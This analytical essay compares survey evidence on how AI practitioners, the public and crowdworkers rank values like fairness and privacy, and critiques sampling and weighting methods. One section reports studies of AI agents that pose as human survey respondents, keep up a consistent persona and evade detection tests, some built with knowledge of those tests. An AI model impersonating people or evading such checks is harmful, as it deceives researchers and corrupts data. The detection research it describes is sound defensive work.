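Most practitioners who chose fairness would want the clinic's system to use separate rules for women and men if that made it equally accurate, while most members of the public who chose fairness would object. The 25-point difference is far larger than its margin of error of about six points. An ordinary survey would miss this difference and find that the two groups agree about fairness.

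The same design could also support the simpler surveys. If both groups split between the meanings in similar proportions, researchers would have much better grounds for comparing how often each group picks "fairness".

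## Whether AI practitioners and the public rank values differently

Until someone runs such a study, the 2022 survey remains the main evidence that AI practitioners and the public have different priorities. Practitioners chose fairness more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. This gap may have changed, because the survey asked about systems that make predictions, at a time when few people used chatbots or AI agents. The recruitment method may also have exaggerated the gap. Jakesch and colleagues found most of their practitioners through an open call on Twitter, and people who answer a public call about AI ethics may care more about fairness than other practitioners do.

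### The later studies

Four newer surveys provide a partial check. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the polling organisation Pew, compared American adults with AI experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed practitioners and members of the public, mostly in Europe. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) asked users, builders and policymakers in 27 countries about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) asked software developers at Microsoft about the AI tools they work with. It has no public sample, but it shows what developers want when they are the users.

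| Study | Practitioners | Public | What people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,013 authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences | 5,410 adults from a probability panel | What they expect from AI, and how much bias, job loss and other problems concern them |
| Loakman and Lin | 76 people from universities and industry, found through email lists, social media and industry contacts | 212 volunteers, found through similar channels, Reddit and a survey-exchange site | Whether companies should be able to train models on public data "without explicit informed consent", among other questions |
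| Smith and colleagues | 94 builders, from an online research platform and the researchers' own networks | 250 users, mostly from the same platform | Which two things matter most when they use AI, and which goals transparency should serve |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | 860 developers, from a random sample of 8,000 at Microsoft | None | Which five of eight principles matter most in AI tools for their kind of work |

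Only Pew Research Center surveyed a probability sample of the public, with a reported margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Nobody has reliable figures on the makeup of the AI field, so McClain and colleagues couldn't weight the experts' answers, which represent only the experts who replied. None of the four surveys repeated the 2022 questionnaire, so a gap that appears in one survey but not another may come from differences in the questions.

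### Differences in expectations and knowledge

The largest gaps in the Pew comparison are in people's forecasts. Among experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Two people with the same values can make different forecasts, so these gaps may not reflect different values.

Expectations also affect answers that sound more like values. In the same survey, 56% of the public and 25% of experts were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs. But 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39% of experts, so the gap in concern may reflect different forecasts rather than experts caring less about workers.

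By a rough calculation, different expectations about job losses could explain about half of the 31-point gap in concern between the public and experts. Suppose that only people who expect job losses worry about them. Then about 88% of the members of the public who expect losses are highly concerned, compared with about 64% of the experts who expect them. If experts had expected losses as often as the public did, which was 64% of the time, about 41% of all experts would have been highly concerned. The remaining gap of 15 points could reflect values, or experts' confidence that their own jobs are safe.

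Experts and the public hardly differed on most of the concerns closest to the values in the 2022 survey. In each group, 55% were highly concerned about bias in AI decisions. Inaccurate information worried 70% of experts and 66% of the public, and 57% of experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The groups differed more on loss of human connection, which worried 37% of experts and 57% of the public.

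Some gaps come from differences in knowledge. For example, 62% of experts but only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, probably because experts knew more about driverless vehicles. Smith and colleagues asked about system cards, documents in which a developer describes an AI system and its limits. Only 29% of users knew of them, compared with 73% of builders, so a user who doesn't ask for a system card may never have heard of one. But even users who knew about system cards rated them less useful than builders did (69 versus 80 out of 100), so knowledge doesn't explain the whole difference.

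Gender explains only a small part of experts' optimism. Among the experts in the Pew survey, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. Gender therefore explains about a sixth of the gap, close to the share of practitioners' lower ratings in 2022 that gender and race explained.

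Politics explained part of the 2022 difference over fairness. It is harder to rule out in the November 2026 studies by Loakman and Lin and by Smith and colleagues, because neither reports its respondents' political views. If the builders in those samples were more liberal than the users or the public, politics could explain some of the apparent effect of profession.

### Self-interest and training data

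The widest gap on a question about what companies should be allowed to do comes from Loakman and Lin, who found that 31% of practitioners but 4% of the public favoured letting companies train models on other people's material without consent. They discuss this as a result about copyright, but the question didn't mention copyright and asked about "publicly available data", with social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos as examples. Some respondents may have been thinking of their privacy, and others of artists' income.

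With samples of this size, the margin of error on the 27-point gap would be about 11 points if the samples were random, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The way participants were recruited still could, because people who answer a survey about AI on Reddit may object more strongly to AI companies than people who don't.

Loakman and Lin suggest that self-interest plays a part. Practitioners have to obtain licences if the law requires consent, and they may earn more or advance faster if it doesn't. Members of the public may see their work used to train a system that could replace them. Practitioners also know more about how much data a model needs, so they might have a better idea of what a consent rule would cost. But general technical knowledge doesn't seem to be enough to change people's minds. About 30% of the public sample worked in technology outside AI, and their answers didn't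 differ significantly from everyone else's.

If self-interest is the reason, people at AI companies should favour training without consent more than academics do. Loakman and Lin combined the two groups, so their figure of 31% can't show whether this is true. On a related question, the Pew survey found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in government, so the academics weren't more distrustful of every institution.

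That 21-point gap between two kinds of expert is much larger than the four-point gap on the same question between all experts (55%) and the public (59%). Company staff may be defending their employers, or they may have seen safeguards that outsiders haven't. Either way, a survey of mostly academics could lead to a different conclusion about "practitioners" than a survey of mostly company staff.

Most practitioners (64%) also opposed training without consent, as did 90% of the public, so their disagreement over consent isn't a reversed ranking. In the 2022 survey, the explanation of privacy included asking people for consent, and majorities of both groups put privacy ahead of performance. Practitioners may sincerely rank privacy highly and still be more willing than the public to make an exception for the data their work depends on. A survey that asks only about the word "privacy" wouldn't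 show this difference.

### Where practitioners place fairness

Studies disagree about whether practitioners put fairness near the top. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, an August 2026 review of 161 studies, found four that explicitly compared how practitioners prioritize different values. Privacy came first in all four, which the review connects to the influence of privacy law. The 2022 survey and a 2023 study by Khan and colleagues also put fairness and transparency fairly high. But studies by Pant and colleagues in 2024 and Olson and colleagues in 2025 found that practitioners ranked both below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility.

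The reviewers attribute the disagreement to differences in samples and settings. The review also describes growing awareness of fairness over the same years, so a general loss of interest in it is an unlikely cause. In one comparison, a larger share of practitioners considered fairness important in 2024 than in a 2019 study, although the samples differed. People can come to care more about fairness without ranking it higher if they also come to care more about reliability.

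Fairness ranked much lower in the Microsoft survey. Choudhuri and colleagues borrowed the 2022 format and had developers pick five of eight principles. If developers had chosen at random, they would have picked each principle 62.5% of the time. They picked reliability and safety 85% of the time, privacy and security 77%, and transparency 72%, but fairness and inclusiveness only 32% each.

These developers were choosing what they wanted in tools that help them write and test software. When a tool fixes a bug, its user has little reason to think about bias between groups of people. In the study's statistical model, a typical developer has about a 17% probability of picking fairness for coding and similar work. The probability is about 39% for writing documentation, mentoring and communicating with clients. Some developers explained that AI tools in these areas had to work for all customers.

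The picks may also reflect what the developers thought was going wrong. "Surely all of them are important but at which stage?" one wrote, adding that current tools didn't yet get the basics right. This developer picked the basics because those needed fixing first. Another developer could value fairness just as much but include it in their five picks because they were already satisfied with the tool's reliability.

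### Asked as a builder or as a user

The Microsoft developers answered as users, whereas the 2022 survey asked practitioners about AI systems in general and what developers should do when values conflict, so those practitioners may have been thinking as builders. This could help explain why fairness ranked so high in one survey and so low in the other, although the surveys also differed in their samples, the values they listed and the products they asked about.

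Smith and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they asked the same builders two questions. The first asked which two of six things mattered most to them when they used generative AI tools. Accuracy and privacy were the top two for builders, users and policymakers. The second asked for up to two of the most important goals of transparency. Builders' top two were privacy and fairness, while users and policymakers chose privacy and the safety, security and reliability of AI systems. Builders were significantly more likely than the other two groups to name fairness.

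Smith and colleagues suggest that fairness becomes a higher priority for builders when they develop systems for other people. A builder who uses a chatbot to summarize a report mostly needs the summary to be right, but when designing a chatbot for millions of customers, the same person has to consider whether it works equally well for all of them. If this is correct, builders have no single fixed ranking for a survey to find, because their ranking depends on whose interests they are thinking about.

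But the topic of the questions changed as well as the role, from using AI to transparency, and nobody was told to answer the second question as a builder. Users also answered both questions, and fairness wasn't among their top two goals for transparency, so the change of topic didn't affect everyone in the same way. Builders could still have chosen fairness because of what they know, since someone who has tested a model for bias will have seen that information about its training data and test results helps to find bias.

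In the study's second test of the idea, everyone first read a chatbot's answer about the location of the magnetic north pole and chose the three kinds of information about the answer they would find most useful, such as its sources or the system's confidence. Builders then imagined they were choosing a model for a new product. The share of builders who chose at least one "governance" feature, such as an independent audit or information about the training data, rose from 56% to 77%.

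Part of this shift may come from the shorter list of options rather than the change of role. The product scenario left out two options from the first scenario, a label saying that AI wrote the text and a view of the system's instructions, neither of which was a governance feature. In the first scenario, respondents as a whole used an average of about 0.31 of their three picks on those two options. Builders' average number of governance picks rose by 0.34, from 0.85 to 1.19, so the shorter list could explain much of the increase.

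A change of setting can also have a large effect even when people's role stays the same. When the scenario for users changed from one about the magnetic north pole to one about a chatbot's answer on a long headache, the share who wanted a statement of what the system should not be used for rose from 12% to 44%. Policymakers read a scenario about writing a policy briefing, but their task was still to judge a chatbot's answer, and they didn't move towards governance features. People's task in the scenario seems to have mattered more than their job title.

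If roles do matter, they complicate every comparison between practitioners and the public. When asked about a bank's lending system, a practitioner may imagine designing it while a member of the public imagines being refused a loan, so the two could give different answers even if they had the same values. But roles can't explain all the differences in people's answers. The review covered only research on practitioners' work, so the respondents in its four surveys presumably answered mostly as builders, and the surveys' findings on fairness still differed.

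### Which differences recur

The most consistent difference is that the public puts more weight on systems that work correctly. In the 2022 survey, the public chose performance and safety more often than practitioners did, and the survey's explanation of a safe system began with reliable performance. Smith and colleagues found that users were more likely than builders to name safety and reliability as a goal of transparency. When both groups answered as users of AI, users were also more likely to choose accuracy, while builders were more likely to want to understand how a system works. A difference in role doesn't easily explain that result. Still, both surveys used non-probability samples, and both groups in the newer survey put accuracy in their top two.

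Practitioners' greater concern for fairness is less consistent. It appears in the 2022 picks and in builders' goals for transparency, but not in the Pew question about bias or in what builders want from AI when they use it themselves. Practitioners seem to emphasize fairness more than the public does in response to some questions, but not others.

The 2022 finding that practitioners rate responsible AI values as less important in general has little support elsewhere. On a scale from 0 to 100, practitioners in that survey rated transparency about nine points lower than otherwise similar members of the public. When Smith and colleagues asked about 13 specific forms of transparency, builders' average rating was 83.7 and users' was 81.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the newer averages aren't adjusted for age, education or politics. But if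 builders generally cared much less about transparency, the newer survey should have shown some sign of it.

The evidence for a gap over training without consent comes from one study with 76 practitioners. It is consistent with practitioners' lower ratings of privacy in 2022, but nobody has repeated the question with better samples. Practitioners were more optimistic than the public in both studies that measured optimism, the Pew survey and Loakman and Lin's. Loakman and Lin found that 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term effects, and both figures are lower than in the Pew survey.

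### A survey that could settle the question

Researchers would need to give the same questionnaire to probability samples of AI practitioners and the public. A randomly chosen half of each group would read that they were on the team building a bank's lending system, and the other half would read that they were applying for a loan. Everyone would then choose from the same list of values. Researchers could add a similar scenario about a chatbot to find out whether the 2022 results apply to newer systems.

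In this invented result, the figures are the share of people who put fairness in their top five:

| | Asked as builders | Asked as users |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | 60% | 40% |
| Public | 58% | 38% |

An ordinary survey doesn't assign roles, so practitioners might answer as builders and the public as users. The survey would then find 60% against 38%, a gap of 22 points. The table shows that 20 of those points come from the role and only two from the group. If practitioners had scored 60% as builders and 58% as users, and the public 40% and 38%, nearly all of the same gap would come from the group. With 500 people in each of the four cells, the margin of error for the difference between practitioners and the public in the same role would be about six points.

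The same survey could test the other explanations. To separate values from expectations, researchers could give everyone the same estimate of how many jobs a system would eliminate before asking how much those losses matter. To test for self-interest, they could, for example, tell half of the respondents that an AI company benefits from training on data without consent, and tell the rest that a public hospital does. If practitioners are more permissive than the public only when an AI company benefits, self-interest is a likely reason. Questions about politics, gender and type of employer would let researchers compare practitioners with similar members of the public.

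Finding the practitioners would be the hardest part, since there is no complete list of them. Researchers could draw names at random from the staff directories of many AI companies and laboratories, much as Choudhuri and colleagues did at Microsoft, and add conference authors. The Microsoft survey produced 860 usable responses from 8,000 invitations, so reaching 1,000 practitioners at the same rate would take about 9,300 invitations. With so few people responding, those who did might still differ from practitioners in general. To check for this, the researchers could offer a random subset a much larger payment and see whether the extra people it attracts give different answers.

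## Whether crowdworkers can stand in for the public

A probability sample of the public is easier to draw than one of practitioners, but it is still slow and expensive. Crowdworkers are an appealing substitute because researchers can often recruit hundreds of them within hours. In the 2022 survey, Jakesch and colleagues paid each crowdworker $2.80 for a median of eight minutes' work, or about $21 an hour. Paying all 755 cost about $2,100 before any platform fees.

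Crowdworkers also label data that developers use to train and test AI systems. If their priorities matched the public's, a company could use its existing labelling platforms to ask them about values. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed them partly to see whether their judgments could stand in for those of a more representative population.

### Recruitment, screening and attention checks

Crowdwork platforms advertise surveys to workers, who decide whether each one is worth their time. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes working full time on Amazon's platform, Mechanical Turk, after an illness made it necessary to work from home. The tasks included surveys and AI training, and the work attracted caregivers, single parents and people with disabilities who had trouble finding ordinary jobs. Amazon closed the platform on September 30,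 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), but other platforms offer the same kind of work.

The crowdworkers in the 2022 survey, who came from the platform Clickworker, were younger than the other participants, but the two groups hardly differed in gender, politics or the share of Black respondents. People who need paid work at home may still differ from their neighbours in ways that a survey doesn't record.

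Researchers screen crowdworkers, for example by country or by how often earlier clients accepted their work. Screening by past approval favours experienced survey takers, and any entry requirement gives people a reason to lie. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a test of Mechanical Turk workers with a record of poor answers. When shown pictures of things with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, 96% of these workers gave the Indian names. The researchers also found people buying and selling worker accounts on Facebook. A sample recruited as American can therefore include people who live elsewhere.

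Attention checks are meant to catch people who answer without reading. In the 2022 survey, participants read a description of each of the four AI systems and then picked which kind of system it was. Jakesch and colleagues removed everyone who failed more than one of these four checks.

If each check had four answer options, someone clicking at random would have had about a 5% chance of staying in the sample. But a careful person who gets one check in ten wrong would also have had a 5% chance of being excluded, and someone who gets three in ten wrong, perhaps because of tiredness or weak English, would have had a 35% chance. Checks like these remove most people who click at random, but also some people with real opinions, especially those who find the survey hard to read.

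### What the exclusions did to the samples

| Group | Recruited | Kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 743 | 516 | 31% |
| Crowdworkers | 755 | 607 | 20% |
| Practitioners | 175 | 140 | 20% |

The crowdworker sample lost a smaller share of its members than the sample recruited to match the census. This doesn't necessarily mean that crowdworkers took the questions more seriously, because they see many attention checks and have a financial reason to pass them. On Mechanical Turk, for instance, clients could reject completed work.

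The survey company Qualtrics matched the public sample to the census before these exclusions. Removing 31% of the sample would preserve the match only if every group failed the checks equally often. Suppose that people under 35 made up 30% of the original sample, and that 45% of them failed, compared with 25% of everyone else. The total loss would be 31%, as in the real survey, but the share of people under 35 would fall from 30% to 24%.

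Weighting can correct that problem. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so people under 35 would count 1.25 times each and everyone else about 0.92 times. Jakesch and colleagues don't report reweighting after the exclusions. They report that the public sample was 52% women and 15% Black, which is close to the census, so any mismatch the exclusions caused was probably in age, income or region.

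Weighting can't show what the excluded people would have said if they had paid attention. Of the 516 people who remained, 76% put safety among their top five values. If 60% of the excluded people would have done the same, the figure for the full sample would be 71%. It would be 53% if none of them would have chosen safety and 83% if all of them would have. Safety would have majority support in each case, but a value with 55% support in the remaining sample might not.

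### What crowdworkers chose in 2022

Crowdworkers, like the public, most often put safety, performance and privacy among their top five values. They chose accountability less often than the public did. Jakesch and colleagues concluded that the two groups' priorities largely aligned, as earlier research on crowdworkers had found.

The ratings for particular settings differed more. The figures below show how far each group's ratings were from those of otherwise similar members of the public, on the 0-to-1 scale where one answer step is 0.25. Brackets mark differences that aren't statistically significant.

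| Value | Crowdworkers | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | (+0.005) | −0.08 |
| Safety | (−0.020) | −0.057 |
| Performance | (+0.002) | (−0.052) |
| Accountability | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Fairness | −0.06 | −0.057 |
| Transparency | −0.032 | −0.09 |
| Autonomy | −0.041 | (+0.005) |

On average, crowdworkers' ratings were about half as far from the public's as practitioners' ratings were. Crowdworkers are a good substitute for the public on privacy, safety and performance. But they rated fairness as far below the public as practitioners did, and practitioners were closer to the public on autonomy. All these gaps are less than half a step on the answer scale, so they matter more for comparing groups than for finding out whether people care about fairness at all.

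### Performance against fairness

The published results are inconsistent on one trade-off, between performance and fairness. Jakesch and colleagues write that crowdworkers were less likely than the public to put performance ahead of fairness. But the crowdworker coefficient in their regression is +0.152, and the other results suggest that a positive coefficient means a preference for performance. The coefficients are positive for the clinic and the streaming service, where people favoured performance, and negative for liberal respondents, who favoured fairness.

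The layout of the results may explain the discrepancy. Jakesch and colleagues write that positive numbers mean a preference for the "top value". Their bar chart of the same answers has fairness at the top and performance at the bottom, so a reader who applied that layout to the regression would take +0.152 as a preference for fairness. But this reading fails for other questions. The chart has performance above privacy, while the regression figures for that pair fit the rest of the paper only if positive numbers mean a preference for privacy.

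The written statement might instead describe raw percentages, while the regression adjusts for age, politics and other characteristics. But the adjustment is unlikely to reverse the result, because crowdworkers differed from other participants mainly in age, and age had little effect on this question. The regression therefore supports the conclusion that crowdworkers leaned more towards performance than the public did, although this conclusion still needs checking against the original data.

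This was the only one of the five trade-offs on which crowdworkers clearly differed from the public. It was also the one on which the public split almost evenly, so even a modest lean among crowdworkers could turn a near tie into a majority. Practitioners leaned the opposite way from crowdworkers, towards fairness. A company that used crowdworkers to check its practitioners' priorities would therefore overestimate how much practitioners and the public disagree.

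Crowdworkers also influenced the results for the four scenarios. Jakesch and colleagues combined all three groups into a sample that was 48% crowdworkers, and found that people favoured performance in the clinic and fairness at the bank. Those results describe the participants as a whole rather than the American public.

### Why the margin of error is too small

By the usual formula, the margin of error is about four percentage points for the public's 76% figure for safety and about eight points for a practitioner figure near 50%. Excluding respondents added less than one point to the public's margin, which would otherwise have been about three points.

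That small increase is misleading because the margin doesn't account for any bias from who signed up, who failed the checks and who never goes online. In the example above, the excluded people's views moved the figure for safety by five points, more than the margin.

Another weakness of the comparison between crowdworkers and the public is that the public sample also consisted of people willing to take an online survey for compensation. If such people share an outlook that others don't, the two samples would agree with each other but misrepresent the public. Also, with groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference between two percentages near 50% is about six points, so the survey could easily have missed a gap of four or five points.

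### Answers written by AI

The 2022 survey came out before ChatGPT, so chatbots are unlikely to have written many of its answers, but anyone repeating it now would have to consider that possibility. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood published an experiment in the journal PNAS with an AI agent that could complete online surveys by itself. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that the agent kept up a consistent human persona and evaded nearly all existing detection methods. Because the 2024 election was close, between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before it. That many would hardly affect a result like 76% for safety, but could easily change whether performance or fairness came out ahead.

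Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not measure how many agents are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. One author works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

The best evidence on how often AI agents answer online surveys comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026). They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that caught many agents but hardly any people, and used them on seven online platforms. The share of responses that failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared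 with 2.4% among the people tested in person.

The seven included both suppliers of respondents for the 2022 survey, Clickworker and the Qualtrics panel, which had failure rates of about 14% and 20%. With only about 100 responses from each, chance could explain the difference, but there is no sign that paying for a census-matched panel protects against AI answers.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 analysis that found much less suspected AI use. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool because the company hasn't released it. The two studies also counted different things. The Prolific study looked for text that a human probably hadn't written, while Zhang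 and colleagues flagged anyone who failed any of five tests, which could include people who looked up answers or pasted text.

AI agents are probably rare on the best platforms but common enough on others to change survey results. Mechanical Turk, the worst case, has closed, though some of its fraudulent accounts may have moved to other platforms.

Partial help from a chatbot is harder to measure and probably more common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot survey on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Some may only have wanted a translation, but many of the answers looked machine-written. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use of language models at nearly a third in text-heavy crowdwork. People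 have less reason to ask for help when they only tick boxes, so chatbot use matters more for written answers than for questions like those in the 2022 survey.

### How AI answers could distort a survey of values

AI-written answers tend to resemble one another, so too many of them would add noise and make the public look more united than it is. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compares answers that people wrote before ChatGPT with model-written ones, and finds the model-written answers more uniform and more positive.

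Answers generated by language models could also hide the difference between the public and practitioners. When Yamani and colleagues gave the 2022 survey to language models, the most consistent ones picked the same five values as practitioners, including fairness. Suppose 50% of real respondents choose fairness, and models that always choose it supply 15% of the answers. The survey would report that 57.5% chose fairness. Researchers can't correct for this without knowing which answers are fake, because newer models may choose differently and users can tell a model what kind of person to imitate.

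Ordinary attention checks can make the problem worse. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 responses, 850 come from people and 150 from AI agents. If the checks remove 20% of the people and none of the agents, the agents' share rises from 15% to about 18%.

Tests designed to catch AI do better, but they make mistakes too. If 2.4% of real people fail them, nearly four in ten of the responses flagged on Prolific could have come from real people. Zhang and colleagues also asked independent experts to build agents that could pass the tests. The tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were, but they never caught the final version of an agent whose designer did know. That agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so using it for fraud would lose money at that price, but AI tends to get cheaper. Rilla and colleagues expect detection to remain an arms race in which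 no single test works for long.

Open invitations are more exposed to fake responses than platforms that verify their members. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a 2025 survey on foot care that its researchers promoted on social media and elsewhere. The survey received 32 responses in its first three weeks, and the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. Jakesch and colleagues found most of their practitioners through an open call on Twitter, which would be risky today.

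Dishonest and careless people may still be the larger problem. The psychologist Justin Sulik tells the Association for Psychological Science that 5% to 10% of online data is likely to be junk, depending on the platform. Junk answers distort estimates of rare views the most. If 1% of people want AI developers to ignore safety, but another 5% of the sample say yes to everything, about 6% will appear to hold that view when asked a yes-or-no question.

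### People who never join a panel

Even if every respondent were human and attentive, an online panel would leave out people who have no internet access, aren't confident with computers or don't want to share their opinions with a company. Several of these traits probably affect what someone wants from AI. A person who avoids computers may care more about being able to reach a human, and someone who distrusts companies with personal data may care more about privacy.

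Weighting can correct for too few older people in a panel, but not for the panel having the wrong older people. Suppose that people over 65 make up 20% of the population and 8% of a crowdworker sample, and that researchers ask whether privacy should come before performance:

| | Share choosing privacy |
|---|---|
| People under 65 | 55% |
| Older people who join panels | 60% |
| All older people | 70% |
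| Whole population | 58% |
| Crowdworker sample, unweighted | 55.4% |
| Crowdworker sample, weighted by age | 56% |

Counting each older respondent 2.5 times closes less than a quarter of the gap between 55.4% and the true figure of 58%, because the older panel members are being used to represent people who disagree with them. Recruiting more crowdworkers wouldn't remove this bias. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, so a sample of 607 with these weights would be about as precise as an unweighted sample of 508.

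Tahaei and colleagues found loose claims of representativeness in their review, and they also urge caution about claims that weighting has fixed a sample. Researchers have exploited some marginalized groups in the past, and members of these groups may be less willing to take part. Discriminatory questions may put off more of them. Weighting then uses the few who answer to represent people who refused, perhaps because of the experiences that researchers wanted to learn about.

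Crowdwork itself could also affect people's answers. Crowdworkers may know more than other people about how companies collect data, and may depend on AI companies for income. Weighting by age, sex and race doesn't adjust for either of these differences. But crowdworkers are the right people to ask if a company wants to know how AI affects the people who label its data.

### When crowdworkers are good enough

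Crowdworkers are well suited to testing a questionnaire. Jakesch and colleagues, for example, used crowdworkers to test their explanations of the values. Pilot participants don't have to be demographically representative of the public to show that a question is confusing. However, a question that is clear to experienced survey takers may still confuse other people.

Like other convenience samples, crowdworkers are useful for experiments that compare two wordings of a question, although the size of the effect could differ for other people.

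Crowdworkers can stand in for the public when a result is too lopsided for any plausible bias to reverse. If 76% of crowdworkers chose safety, the public's figure would have to be more than 26 points lower for support to fall below half, and nothing in the 2022 results suggests a gap of that size. But a 52% majority of crowdworkers for performance over fairness would be nearly useless as evidence about the public, however many took part. Crowdworker surveys are also poor evidence about small minorities, rare opinions and questions where confidence with computers is likely to matter.

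For these cases, researchers would need to give the same questionnaire during the same weeks to crowdworkers and to people at randomly sampled home addresses. Westwood suggests that surveys may have to return to this kind of sampling anyway because of AI. People without internet access could answer on paper or by telephone, although the change of format might affect some answers. The researchers would also have to confirm that the crowdworkers were real people, perhaps with short video calls to a random subset.

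Researchers comparing crowdworkers with the public should decide beforehand how large a difference they would accept, such as five points. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin on a difference near 50% would be about three points, so an observed gap of one point would rule out a true gap of five. The 2022 samples couldn't have ruled out a gap that size even if the two groups had given identical answers. If most questions passed this test, companies could keep using crowdworkers for those and pay for the address sample only where the two groups had differed.

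## Whether detailed answers can be collected from thousands of people

Even a sample of real, attentive and representative people will give little detail if they can only tick boxes. An interviewer can ask them what they mean and why, but somebody has to conduct each interview and read the transcript, so interview studies are usually small. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) describes this as a tension between scalability and adaptability. With a fixed questionnaire, everyone gets the same wording, which makes the answers easier to compare, but nobody can clear up a misunderstanding or ask for an example. Chatbots could ease the tension, because one program can hold thousands of conversations at once and adjust its questions in each.

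### Public value forums

Researchers were combining discussion with measurement long before chatbots could help. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* (Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, 1990) describes two "public value forums" in which selected members of the West German public considered long-term energy policy. The forums paired focus groups with a numerical method from decision analysis. In its simplest version, participants give each goal a weight, and experts estimate how well each policy would meet each goal. Each estimate is multiplied by the goal's weight, and the results are added to give the policy's score.

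In this invented example, one participant's weights add up to 1 and the experts' marks run from 0 to 100:

| Goal | Weight | Coal | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 0.5 | 80 | 60 |
| Clean air | 0.3 | 20 | 90 |
| Secure supply | 0.2 | 90 | 60 |
| Score | | 64 | 69 |

If this participant had first favoured coal, the result would contradict that choice. They could decide that they had given secure supply too little weight, or had overlooked how much they cared about clean air.

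In the real forums, participants' formal weights often conflicted with their intuitive judgments in this way. Participants were eager to resolve the inconsistencies and did so, moving towards more moderate policies in the process. The method also separates values from expectations, because the public supplies the weights and the experts supply the forecasts. Polls that ask people how worried they are about AI mix the two.

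The forums helped people to build a defensible answer, as Gregory and colleagues later recommended. *Acceptable Input* similarly argued for using decision analysis in public deliberation, on the grounds that people need help to work out what their values imply in a specific setting. But such help can also influence people's answers. The move towards moderate policies may have come from clearer thinking, or from sitting in a room with people who disagreed. The forums also took so much time and money that Keeney and colleagues recommended them mainly for small groups of opinion leaders and stakeholder representatives, rather than large representative samples.

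### Moral graph elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used GPT-4 to interview participants. GPT-4 is a language model from OpenAI, which also supported the research. They call their method moral graph elicitation. Each participant first chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose 10-year-old refused to do homework, and one from someone asking which weapons the January 6 rioters had used. The participant then told GPT-4 what a chatbot should consider when answering that question.

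Many people start with a slogan or a rule, so GPT-4 asked follow-up questions to find out what they attend to when they make such choices themselves. It could ask what good thing a rule is meant to protect, when the person had last lived by it, or whom they admired for living that way. It also checked which considerations mattered for their own sake. In Klingefjord and colleagues' example of choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, the wish for an intimate setting expresses a value, but the need for the restaurant to be open does not.

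GPT-4 then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to look out for, which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card. The cards can separate different meanings of the same word. Honesty, for example, can become three cards: one about admitting the limits of the evidence, one about choosing words that the listener won't misinterpret, and one about speaking in line with one's authentic self even when that is hard. A developer could turn each card into a different instruction.

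In the second stage, participants judged which values were wiser. The researchers defined value A as wiser than value B in a given context if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there. A might clarify what was important about B, or balance B with other concerns. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another in a context such as advising someone in distress. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If most participants agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

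The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages, to pick the leading values. Suppose people judge value A wiser than B and C, and value D wiser than A. Each judgment is an arrow pointing to the wiser value, so A has two arrows and D has one. Counting arrows would rank A first, but PageRank ranks D first because D's score also reflects the values that A improved on.

The study recruited 500 Americans who matched the population on age, sex and political affiliation. They took a median of 15 minutes and produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly, even if others had voted that a different one was wiser. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values.

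Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that the views of people with relevant experience would rank highest without anyone choosing experts in advance. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank results but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since it concerns one value, one question and about 13 conversations.

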